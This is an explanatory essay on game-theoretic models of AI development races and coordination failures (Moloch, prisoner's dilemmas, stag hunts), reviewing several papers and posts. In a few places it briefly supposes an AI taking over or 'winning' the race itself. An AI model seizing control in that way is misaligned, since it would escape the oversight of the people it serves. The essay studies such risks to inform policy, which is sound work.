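# Competitive Traps in AI Risk Arguments: Five Mechanisms and Their Remedies

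## What is a competitive trap, and why does one name cover several mechanisms?

"Competitive trap" is an umbrella term for any process in which competition is said to produce a result that the competitors do not want. Writers on AI also call this a race to the bottom, a coordination failure, a multipolar trap ("multipolar" because many independent parties hold power and none of them rules the rest), or Moloch, after a Canaanite god. Much of the case for worrying about AI depends on the argument that good judgement is not enough for safety, because a company or government that stops alone when the danger grows will lose to those that continue.

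In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers (the companies building the most capable AI models) signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, in case it is needed. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Experts cited in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave the usual reason, that a company that slowed alone would risk falling behind less cautious rivals. By September, the heads of several of these companies were also calling for a slowdown. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) noted that they could in theory slow their AI development at any time, but that competition, profit and opposition from President Trump stood in the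 way.

The argument has three steps: everyone would rather slow down, nobody can, and therefore disaster follows. Some people reject the second step. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause by one company that ends if the others do not follow. But people who accept the step may mean different things by it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected comments from people who signed the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no single actor is willing to stop alone. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wrote that competitive pressure rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk. Gao is describing a decision, whereas Wolfe's claim could be true even if nobody decided anything, because companies that are rewarded for recklessness grow.

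### Two firms and a skipped test

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has precise terms for the parts of this argument. A small example with invented numbers can introduce them.

Two firms, Alder and Birch, must each decide whether to test a new AI model for six months or release it at once. If both test, each earns $3 billion. Skipping the tests brings a firm another $4 billion in early sales, but it also makes an accident more likely, and an accident with either model would turn customers against both firms. The added accident risk from each skipped test costs each firm an expected $3 billion. A payoff matrix is a table of the results for every combination of choices. In this one, Alder's earnings come first, in billions of dollars.

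| | Birch tests | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder skips** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch tests, Alder gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If Birch skips, Alder gets 0 by testing and 1 by skipping. Skipping earns Alder 1 more either way, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does. Birch faces the same payoffs, so both firms skip and each earns 1. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium because neither firm gains by changing alone; a firm that went back to testing would fall from 1 to 0. If both had tested, each would have earned 3. Economists would call the outcome where both skip Pareto inferior to the one where both test, because it is worse for somebody and better for nobody. Here it is worse for both firms, which is what "worse for everyone" means precisely.

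This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S. T is the "temptation" payoff for defecting while the other cooperates (4 here), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0). The argument for defecting requires only that each player know their own payoffs. Alder would earn more by skipping even if it were certain that Birch would test, so the result doesn't depend on distrust, which people often blame.

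The trap in this example comes from an externality. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes an externality as an effect on people not directly involved in a transaction that the price does not fully capture. Each skipped test brings in 4 and does 6 in damage, but the firm that skips it bears only half the damage, or 3, so it still comes out ahead by 1.

The firms face a dilemma only if early sales are worth between 3 and 6. Below 3, each firm would test for its own sake, and no agreement would be necessary. Above 6, both firms would skip testing and be better off than if both had tested, so they are not trapped. People hurt by accidents may still have every reason to object, but the matrix leaves out their losses. The claim that competition harms bystanders is therefore separate from the claim that it forces a result no competitor wants. People arguing about AI risk frequently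 make the second claim when their conclusion depends on the first.

### Alexander's fourteen examples

The habit of treating all such situations as one thing comes largely from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", in which Moloch is what has ruined civilization. Personifying the system as a god makes it clear that no one is in charge, and that people can keep up an arrangement they all hate.

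The essay has fourteen examples. In the first ten the competition is fierce:

- the prisoner's dilemma
- dollar auctions, in which peculiar bidding rules lead somebody to pay ten dollars for a one-dollar bill
- fish farmers who pollute the lake they share
- rats that breed on an island until food runs short
- sweatshop owners who would go bankrupt if they raised wages
- families that take on a second job to outbid each other for houses near good schools
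- the spread of agriculture
- arms races
- cancer
- governments that cut taxes and regulations to attract business

The last four are education, science, corporate welfare and the US Congress. Alexander described these as a slightly different kind of trap, in which an outside force, usually social stigma, limits the competition enough that it wastes resources without causing ruin.

Alexander wrote that one principle unites them all. People compete for one thing, and a chance comes up to get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance do well, and those who refuse it die out. Eventually everyone is in about the same relative position as before but worse off in absolute terms. This repeats until nothing is left to give up.

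This powerful paragraph contains two different stories. Families bidding for houses fit the part about relative standing, because when they all take second jobs, each ends up with much the same house as before and less time at home. But the families who refuse do not die out. The rats on Alexander's island fit the part about dying out. Some rats give up making art in order to forage, slightly fewer of them die in each generation, and eventually there are no artists left to keep their relative standing.

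Later writers also put several mechanisms under one name. The Alignment Forum's *Moloch*, a wiki entry on a site for AI alignment research, has a single example that combines four mechanisms. Scientists spend more and more time on grant applications, but the money does not grow, so only a scientist's rank among the applicants counts. Each must write more because the others do, which the entry calls a Red Queen race. A scientist who opts out soon loses the post to one who has not. And if all of them promised to write less, each would gain by breaking the promise. The AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems*, a textbook chapter by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, groups game theory, theories of international conflict and Darwinian selection under one heading, which it introduces with rational agents who pursue their own interest. But selection does not require rational agents, since it also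 acts on cancer cells, which have no interests to reason about.

Press coverage also treats different games as one. Daily Baltic's *AI developers face a classic prisoner's dilemma* (2026) reports a commentary by Kristjan Port, an Estonian technology commentator, who moves from the prisoner's dilemma to a war of attrition, in which neither side wants to give in first. In a war of attrition, both sides suffer losses while they hold out, and the last to quit takes the prize. The best move against a rival who will never quit is therefore to quit at once, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma yielding is never the best reply.

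### Does one process unite the examples?

Jonah Wilberg's *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, though sympathetic to Alexander, argues that his principle does not fit the first example on his list, the ordinary one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for three reasons. First, a defector gets a higher payoff but does not learn to become more *competitive* by sacrificing a shared value. Second, a lone cooperator scores badly but is not outcompeted and does not die out. Third, no process continues until things cannot get worse, because the players choose only once and get a result that both like less than another they could have had.

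The principle still fails if Alexander had more than one round in mind. He may have, since the two players in the essay "keep ending up" at mutual defection, and Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, reads the example as an iterated prisoner's dilemma, one that the same players repeat. Repetition gives the example some duration, but the hundredth round of mutual defection harms each player exactly as much as the first did, and both players are still there. Repetition also makes escape easier, because a player can now punish or reward what the other did earlier.

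Wilberg still thinks Alexander identified something real, and that the rats, the sweatshops and the cancer show what it was. The model for these three is an evolutionary prisoner's dilemma. Each member of a very large population is a cooperator or a defector by type. Members meet in random pairs, play one round, and reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. With Alder's and Birch's payoffs, and half of the population testing and half skipping, the testers average 1.5 and the skippers 2.5. The skippers' share therefore grows until almost no testers are left (the replicator equation gives the exact rate). No firm switches strategy in this model, but members really do die out, and the decline really does continue to a floor. Wilberg does not apply the model to all fourteen examples, and doubts that any single model would fit them.

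A more radical objection is that no single force unites these mechanisms. Richard Ngo's dialogue "Meditations on Mot", to which Wilberg replies, introduces a second Canaanite god, Mot, who stands for the lack of technology and is blamed for diseases that medicine cannot yet cure and for the absence of flying cars. Mot is not a real force, because lacking a technology is the default condition. Nobody needs to explain why people once lacked steam engines. Ngo claims that the same is true of coordination. People fail to act together unless somebody has done the slow work of inventing and building institutions that let them, and the limited liability company was as much an invention as the steam engine. On this view, "Moloch" may serve as a rallying cry, but it explains nothing and encourages people to look for one enemy to kill.

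Wilberg replies that Ngo has refuted only the loose reading of Moloch, on which it means any collective action problem. On the evolutionary reading, there is a single process with a definite law of motion, and Wilberg argues that its pull on the number of cooperators is as literal a force as gravity. This reply works for the core cases, but it leaves the dollar auction and the one-shot prisoner's dilemma without a unifying force, which is what Ngo said about them. The law of motion also depends on the model's assumptions. In the discussion under the post, Wilberg agrees that cooperation can survive in evolutionary models if players remember past games, or if the population has a spatial structure, so that members no longer meet at random. Frontier developers are few and watch each other closely, so they are very different from the model's infinite population of strangers.

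Both of them, then, give reasons to stop asking whether Moloch is at work in a given case and to ask which mechanism is. At least five go by the name:

- In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- In *positional competition*, the rivals want something whose value depends on rank, so that one competitor's gain in rank is another's loss.
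- In a *Red Queen race*, each side must keep improving just to hold its place, because its rivals keep adapting.
- Through a *selection effect*, a population changes because some types grow or survive more than others, without any member changing its choice.
- In *proxy gaming*, competitors raise a measured score in ways that do not raise, or that lower, the thing the score is supposed to track.

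Identifying the right mechanism matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another. A $2 billion fine for every skipped test ends Alder and Birch's dilemma, because skipping a test then loses a firm $1 billion instead of gaining it $1 billion. A fine does not make second place worth more to a firm that only wants to be first, though it can make the contest for first place cheaper or safer. A Red Queen race continues as long as any side keeps adapting, including a side that no regulator can reach. If the problem is selection, a promise from every existing firm works only until a firm that never promised outgrows them, so the rule has to bind newcomers too. If the problem is proxy gaming, the fine may make matters worse, since Alder can avoid it by running the cheapest procedure that counts as a test.

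## Is the race to build advanced AI a prisoner's dilemma?

Alder and Birch face a prisoner's dilemma because their made-up payoffs have the right order. To call the real race to build advanced AI a prisoner's dilemma, one has to show that its payoffs have the same order. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the philosopher Vaughn Papenhausen (2026) disagrees with two people who think they do.

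Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international treaty on AI safety were fanciful. In a tight race, a country a few months behind might never catch up, so "any arms control equilibrium" seemed to him "extremely unstable", even between governments that took the danger seriously. Hunter Ash made a related argument on social media in 2026. Countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, and fear of retaliation keeps them from doing so. But if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field) is as dangerous as some fear, building it is the same as using it, and a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%".

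Papenhausen reads both as describing a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would prefer that neither build advanced AI, but would build it regardless of what the other did. Papenhausen disputes the second claim, that each side would build it regardless.

### A model of one decision

Two players, say the US and China, each choose once whether to build superintelligence or to pause. If both pause, each gets 0. If only one builds, its AI causes a disaster with probability p, and both sides lose D. Otherwise the AI does what its makers want, so they gain W and the other side loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Only the first AI matters, because it can defeat any later one or prevent it from being built.

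One player's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −(1 − p)W − pD |
| **Build** | (1 − p)W − pD | −pD |

In the bottom right cell, an even chance of winning W and of losing W cancels out, which leaves only the disaster.

If the rival builds, building is better than pausing by (1 − p)W, which is positive unless disaster is certain. If the rival pauses, building is better only when (1 − p)W is greater than pD. Rearranging gives the threshold:

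p < W / (W + D)

Below the threshold, building is the dominant strategy, but both players would rather get 0 than −pD, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each player does best to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other will not. This is a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. The name comes from a story about hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag.

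If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, so that W is 1 and D is 9, the threshold is 10%.

| Chance of disaster | Both pause | Build alone | Pause alone | Both build | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −1.40 | −0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −2.60 | −1.80 | Stag hunt |

At a 5% chance of disaster, a player whose rival pauses can gain 0.50 by building. At 20%, the player would lose 1.00 by building, so it has no reason to build even if nobody would punish it. The threshold falls to 1% if a disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and it reaches Ash's 50% only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good.

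Each test that Alder or Birch skipped did the same damage whatever the other firm did. In Papenhausen's model, by contrast, the first player to build creates all of the risk, so a player whose rival is already building loses nothing by joining in. If the rival has paused, the player's own choice determines whether there is any danger.

On Papenhausen's numbers, the AI race above the threshold has the same structure as the nuclear standoff that Ash contrasted it with. Papenhausen models building nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, in which an arsenal costs 1 and a country with the only arsenal can take 2 from its rival, but models firing them as a stag hunt. A country that strikes first loses 2 to retaliation, so it would rather refrain. If the other side is going to strike anyway, though, striking too reduces the country's losses from 5 to 4 by destroying some of the other side's missiles.

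### How sure of the rival must a player be?

A stag hunt has two equilibria, one in which both sides pause and one in which both build. If the AI race is a stag hunt, a mutual pause could last, but the two sides might not reach one.

The model also gives the confidence a player needs. Building improves a player's position by (1 − p)W in either case: it wins W instead of nothing if the rival pauses, and it turns a certain loss into an even contest if the rival builds. The price of building is the added risk, pD, and a player pays that only if the rival would have paused. If q is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice when

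q × pD > (1 − p)W

With W at 1, D at 9 and a 20% chance of disaster, the condition becomes 1.8q > 0.8, so a player should pause if it is more than about 44% sure that the rival will. With a 12% chance of disaster, it must be about 81% sure, and with a 10% chance, it would have to be certain.

Papenhausen writes that at this ratio, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to make an agreement feasible. This is true only in the sense that the agreement would be an equilibrium. Just above that threshold, even a small doubt that the other side will comply makes building the better bet. Papenhausen accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part, and argues that once both sides are sure of each other, a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement. Such trust would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma.

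Papenhausen points out that the threshold does not depend on how bad losing is, because nobody loses a race against a rival that has paused. But the worse losing is, the more confident a player must be that its rival will pause. If the penalty for losing is 5 instead of 1, a player facing a 20% chance of disaster must be 71% sure instead of 44%. The fear of losing that drives Ash's argument therefore cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make the good equilibrium much harder to reach.

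### When racing itself adds risk

In the model, the risk p is the same whether one side builds or both do. This is doubtful, since the usual complaint about races is that they leave less time for safety. If p is higher when both sides build, two further games are possible.

Suppose W is still 1 and D is still 9, but the chance of disaster is 5% if one side builds and 30% if both do. Building alone still yields 0.50 and pausing alone −1.40, but mutual building now yields −2.70, the worst result of all. This is chicken, a game in which each player wants to press ahead if the other yields, but both get their worst result if neither yields. In the equilibria where nobody randomizes, one side builds and the other gives way, and each side wants to be the builder.

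In the stag hunt, the more confident a player is that its rival will pause, the more reason it has to pause too. In this game of chicken, that confidence gives it more reason to build, and it should do so once it is more than about 72% sure that the rival will pause. Reassuring a rival could therefore encourage it to build, and a government that wants to win has a reason to look as though it will never stop.

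Now suppose the risk is 20% if one player builds alone and 30% if both race. Building alone yields −1.00, which is worse than pausing together. Pausing alone yields −2.60, which is slightly better than the −2.70 from joining the race. Pausing is now the dominant strategy, so a player should pause whatever its rival does. Papenhausen calls this a Harmony game. The margin is thin in this example, because pausing is dominant only if the race's risk exceeds about 28.9%. In general, the race's risk must exceed the lone builder's risk, p, by more than (1 − p)W/D.

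In a reply to a comment, Papenhausen notes that Harmony becomes more common if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster. Suppose, as an extreme case, that both AIs get built and each independently has probability p of causing the disaster. The risk from a race is then 2p − p², and pausing is the best reply to a builder whenever p is above W/D, which is 11.1% here. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 10%, but the stag hunt now covers only the range from 10% to 11.1%, and above that each player should pause whatever the other does.

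The opposite case is deadlock, in which both players prefer racing together to pausing together. This happens when losing is less bad than winning is good, perhaps because the winner would share some of the benefits. If the payoff for losing is −0.5 instead of −1, and the other numbers stay the same, both players prefer racing whenever the chance of disaster is below about 2.7%. They are then not trapped, just as Alder and Birch are not trapped when early sales are worth more than 6.

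Since small changes in the numbers lead to different games, it is easy to write a plausible story for any of them. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *GT-HARMBENCH*, to test how AI models behave in dangerous situations involving several parties. They had GPT-5.1 go through 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, and pick out the games that could fit each one, with the instruction to "be generous about game fit". The model classified 604 of the entries as involving strategic interaction and assigned them an average of three games each, out of six.

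GPT-5.1 then wrote scenarios with payoffs to match each assigned game. In a prisoner's dilemma about autonomous weapons, for instance, a defence minister explains that accelerating while the rival holds back would be "my best outcome". The scenario is a dilemma because the text stipulates that preference. This is a reasonable way to build a test, and two human annotators could usually recognize the intended game. But the 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 stag hunts in the final set are not evidence of which game real governments or companies are playing. Cobben and colleagues take the overlap between games as evidence that real risks are often strategically ambiguous, but some of that overlap must come from the instruction to be generous.

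### Racing and having a reason to race

Watching what developers do won't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma both build, but so do two players in a stag hunt who distrust each other. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has argued for years that people overlook this distinction. Her *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) separates the fact that many people are building AI very fast from the claim that going fast is in their own interest. Similarly, champions might play chess ferociously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, and any of them who wanted to win would be using the wrong strategy.

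The image in the title illustrates the same point about AI. Several cities are hauling wooden horses through their gates, each trying to beat its enemies, and nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities do it is not a good enough reason to join them. Grace cares about the distinction because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others, and to justify giving up on coordination because rivals will supposedly continue anyway. Both arguments depend on the incentives really being those of a race.

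Grace made the underlying argument in TIME in 2023. One side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing is the losing move. Grace's earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), adds that coordination need not mean persuading everyone to resist temptation. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand because hardly anyone would benefit from eating it. If dangerous AI is similar, people mostly need an accurate view of the danger. This situation is a Harmony game, and it is the most optimistic case. Grace acknowledges that decision-makers might really gain from building risky AI, for instance if the harms come late and they care a great deal about scientific success.

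*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues more systematically that racing is against the racers' interests. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The paper starts with the payoffs it attributes to advocates of racing, which form a prisoner's dilemma: each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. It then revises this model in two steps.

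First, they lower the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1, because racing makes several catastrophes more likely. An AI might take over, whoever controls it might misuse it, or a country about to lose the race might start a war to prevent that. Even perfect technical control of AI would remove only the first of these dangers. Racing also weakens safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. And a test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use to a developer that cannot stop without falling behind.

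Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3. Advocates of racing assume that the winner gets a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough, and a large one may be hard to keep when rivals can steal the model or sabotage the data centres that run it.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but in the table it is still weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than holding back and sometimes better. The first step leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, since 4, 3, 1 and 0 are still in the required order. After the second, a player gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The lone racer's payoff would have to fall below 3 for the game to become a stag hunt.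 The enforceable agreements they recommend, backed by severe economic sanctions, could lower it that far. It could also fall that far if extinction is far worse than domination by a rival, which they say in a footnote might be the case. If mutual racing were worth less than 0 for that reason, a player should hold back even against a racer.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that will race no matter what. They think no such rival exists, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. Their argument therefore goes beyond a single simultaneous choice and considers rivals who respond to each other.

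### Unequal rivals

Two other models test how far these conclusions depend on how the race is set up. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), assumes that one of two countries will build AGI. Each country chooses only whether to go at a normal pace or accelerate. A country improves its chance of being first if it accelerates and its rival does not, but if either accelerates, both face a riskier AGI.

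Suppose that being first is worth 10 more than being second, and that a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a 30% chance of being first, instead of the 50% it would have if it also accelerated. Accelerating is then worth 20% of 10, or 2. If the shared loss is less than 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, both the cautious outcome and the reckless one are equilibria. So despite the report's title, its model produces a prisoner's dilemma only under some conditions, and those conditions closely resemble Papenhausen's. Both models also assume that a second reckless player adds no risk, which is why neither produces a game of chicken.

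*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the rivals are equals. A frontrunner and a laggard each decide whether to race or pause. If a player races and wins, its AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, with a loss of C for everyone. A player that pauses becomes slower but perfectly safe, and it can still win. If both pause, the contest therefore continues, but more slowly and without the risk of catastrophe. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − V, where V, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1.

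Let L be a player's chance of losing when both make the same choice, s the safety level of a racer (0.85 here), and B the boost a player gets from racing against a pauser. A player should pause alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ V(1 − e⁻ᴮ)L / (1 − s) − 1

and should pause even against a rival that races if

C ≥ sV(eᴮ − 1)L / (1 − s) − 1

In one plotted case, the winner takes everything (V is 1) and B is 1.5. Evenly matched rivals then both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, and above that each should pause whatever the other does. If V is only 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 because losing is less bad.

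Unequal rivals can face a situation that the symmetric models leave out. Suppose that the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and that a catastrophe does 2 units of harm. The frontrunner should then pause no matter what the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. But the laggard should race if the frontrunner pauses, since cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. Assurance does not help, because the laggard already knows that the frontrunner will pause and exploits this.

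Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because the perceived cost of losing control of AI is rising. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. These show concern, but C measures the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning, and governments may have come to value winning more as well. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025, which they quote, called it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win the race. The 15% risk is also an assumption, based on surveys of AI researchers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge are very uncertain.

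### Whose payoffs and whose estimates?

In all of these models, racing is against a player's interests only if a disaster would harm that player enough. One commenter on Papenhausen's post replied that the benefit of winning might outweigh the harm of a disaster. A disaster kills everyone alive, but the winner could use the resources of a large part of the universe as it liked. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may also believe they will die if development pauses. If the benefit of winning is twice the harm of a disaster, the threshold rises to 67%, and nearly everyone is back in a prisoner's dilemma.

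Papenhausen answered that government decision-makers do not take life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies may well do so. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma may therefore depend on who the players are. In TIME, Grace made a similar point about companies: whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it can matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. The same p could put two chief executives in a prisoner's dilemma and two governments in a stag hunt. A player that cares about coming first for its own sake would have an even higher W.

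Rivals may also disagree about p. Suppose that W is 1 and D is 9 for both sides, but one government puts the chance of disaster at 5% and the other at 20%. The first should build whatever the other does. The second would pause if the first did, but because the first will build, it builds too. A mutual pause is an equilibrium only if both governments' estimates are above the threshold, so it depends on the lower of the two.

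The problem gets worse if each side trusts itself more than its rival. In Grace's TIME essay, a crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice, but that Bob may sprint anyway, and less carefully. If each side gives its own AI a 5% chance of causing disaster and its rival's 20%, then building alone seems to be worth 0.50, pausing alone −2.60, and racing together −1.05. Both sides are in a prisoner's dilemma by their own estimates, and they act on those estimates. An observer who put both risks at 20% would say that they were in a stag hunt and had misjudged it.

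Public statements by the heads of AI companies do not place them clearly on either side of the threshold. Papenhausen notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and a player that estimates the risk at 10% would pause only if it were certain that its rival would pause too. If a disaster is 99 times as bad, the same player needs to be only about 9% sure of that.

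Even agreement about the risk is not enough unless each side knows the other agrees. Two governments might both put the chance of disaster at 20%, while each believes the other puts it at 5%. Each would expect the other to build and would build in response, even though both would have paused if they had known the other's estimate. Abraham and colleagues therefore want the US and China to share enough information to make an agreed assessment of the risk common knowledge, and to have ways of verifying what the other is doing.

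## Can rivals who watch each other slow down without being forced?

In Papenhausen's model, the US and China each choose once and cannot react to each other. Real developers release new models every few months, see much of what their rivals are doing, and can change course. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, repeated chances to observe and respond can be enough to sustain cooperation.

Suppose Alder and Birch must choose between testing and skipping with every new model, and Alder adopts a conditional strategy, meaning one that depends on what Birch has done. Alder tests as long as Birch has always tested, but if Birch ever skips, Alder skips every test from then on. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. By skipping, Birch can earn 4 instead of 3 once, but afterwards it earns 1 per model instead of 3. Let δ be the value to Birch of a dollar from the next model, compared with a dollar from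 this one. It is lower if Birch is impatient, or doubts that there will be a next model. Birch does best to keep testing if

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. If Birch uses the same strategy, Alder is in the same position, and both firms test without any regulator or contract.

All this depends on Alder finding out. If Birch can release k untested models before Alder notices, it earns 4 each time, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3. When k is 3, δ must be at least 0.69, so slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain, as impatience does.

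Even two patient firms that watch each other may fail to cooperate. Skipping tests is still the best reply to a firm that always skips them, so it remains an equilibrium for both to skip. Cooperation also requires that the firms not know which model will be the last. If both know that it will be the tenth, neither has a reason to test that model. Nothing they do with the ninth can then affect the tenth, so they have no reason to test the ninth either, and so on back to the first.

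In a race to build dangerous AI, each round changes the next, unlike in a standard repeated game. Alder and Birch start every round level, but an AI developer keeps what it has built, so a firm that cheats for six months is still ahead after its rival starts racing too. If the cheater gets far enough ahead, its rival may never be able to retaliate. Retaliation is also dangerous, because racing adds to a risk that both firms share. A disaster would end the game, leaving no future rounds in which the firms could reward or punish each other.

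The payoffs of a single round can also be misleading, so a company that judged each release separately would not notice that it was in a trap. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player gets 2.4 per round for being unsafe while the other is safe, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe, and 0.6 for being safe alone. A single round is a deadlock, because both players would rather be unsafe together than safe together. The dilemma arises because risk builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect a total of 59 each, while two who are always unsafe each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, which is less than 59 once the accumulated risk exceeds about 13%.

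### A race against a safety line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow AI development to a safe pace without government intervention. In their model, two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so it never falls. A safety line represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

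Disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm is on or below the line. Once that firm is above the line, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disaster happens. With a hazard of 0.9, the chance of disaster in a hundredth of a unit of time is about 0.9%. The further the more capable firm is above the line, the higher the hazard can be.

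A firm's own capability raises its profit at rate a, and its rival's capability lowers that profit at a smaller rate, b. If a is 2 and b is 1, a gain of 0.01 in a firm's own capability raises its profit by about 2%, and the same gain by its rival lowers that profit by about 1%. When the two firms advance together, each firm's profit grows at rate a − b.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the safety line. If they pace, moving along the line at speed g, their profits grow at g(a − b) without any risk. With a discount rate of r, this is worth

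1 / (r − g(a − b))

per unit of current profit. If they race, their profits grow faster, at a − b, but they face a hazard that may climb as they leave the line behind. Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number, the effective hazard h, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount. Racing is then worth

1 / (r − (a − b) + h)

Both firms therefore prefer pacing when h is greater than (1 − g)(a − b), the extra profit growth from racing together. Below this cutoff, pacing cannot last. A firm that always races sets the frontier, so it faces the same risk as in a joint race, and the most its rival can do is keep up. The firm can therefore guarantee itself the value of racing, and it will not accept pacing when pacing is worth less.

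A higher cutoff, (1 − g)a, applies to a firm whose rival will race no matter what. If this firm is ahead, it can avoid the risk for a while by slowing to the speed of the line. Slowing reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)a, and the rival does not slow down in return. Racing is therefore the best reply to a committed racer until h exceeds (1 − g)a. Above that, the leader gains by slowing down even if the rival keeps racing.

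When a is 2, b is 1 and g is 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria | Closest one-shot game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Deadlock |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing | Stag hunt |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing only | Harmony |

No row is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm sees the other's capability at once. If one breaks away, its rival responds immediately, so it never builds the lead that would have made cheating worthwhile. The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)b, so the range in which firms can get stuck in a race neither wants is wider when each firm's progress does more damage to the other.

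In these equilibria, each firm responds only to the current positions of the firms and the line. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms remember the past and use a grim trigger, under which both pace until one deviates, and then both race forever. This threat is credible as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, because racing is then itself an equilibrium. The threat can sustain pacing only when firms do better by pacing than by racing, so the lower cutoff does not change if the profit function stays the same.

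### The price of slowing down first

At an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two equally capable firms on the line would each get 0.4 from pacing and 0.3448 from racing. Now suppose one firm is slightly ahead, with a capability of 0.20, exactly on the line, while its rival has 0.10. The leader can race, or slow to the speed of the line and let its rival catch up.

| Leader | Rival | Value to leader, per unit of initial profit |
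|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 0.3448 |
| Slows until level, then races | Races | 0.3396 |
| Slows and keeps pacing | Races until level, then paces | 0.3699 |

Fudenberg and Koh report that the leader's value is 0.3448 if it races and 0.3396 if it slows down against a committed racer. Slowing down therefore lowers its value by about 1.5%, so it is better off racing. If the rival will pace once it is level, their formulas imply that slowing down raises the leader's value to 0.3699, a gain of about 7%. A leader that does not know which kind of rival it faces should slow down if it thinks the chance that the rival will pace is more than about 17%.

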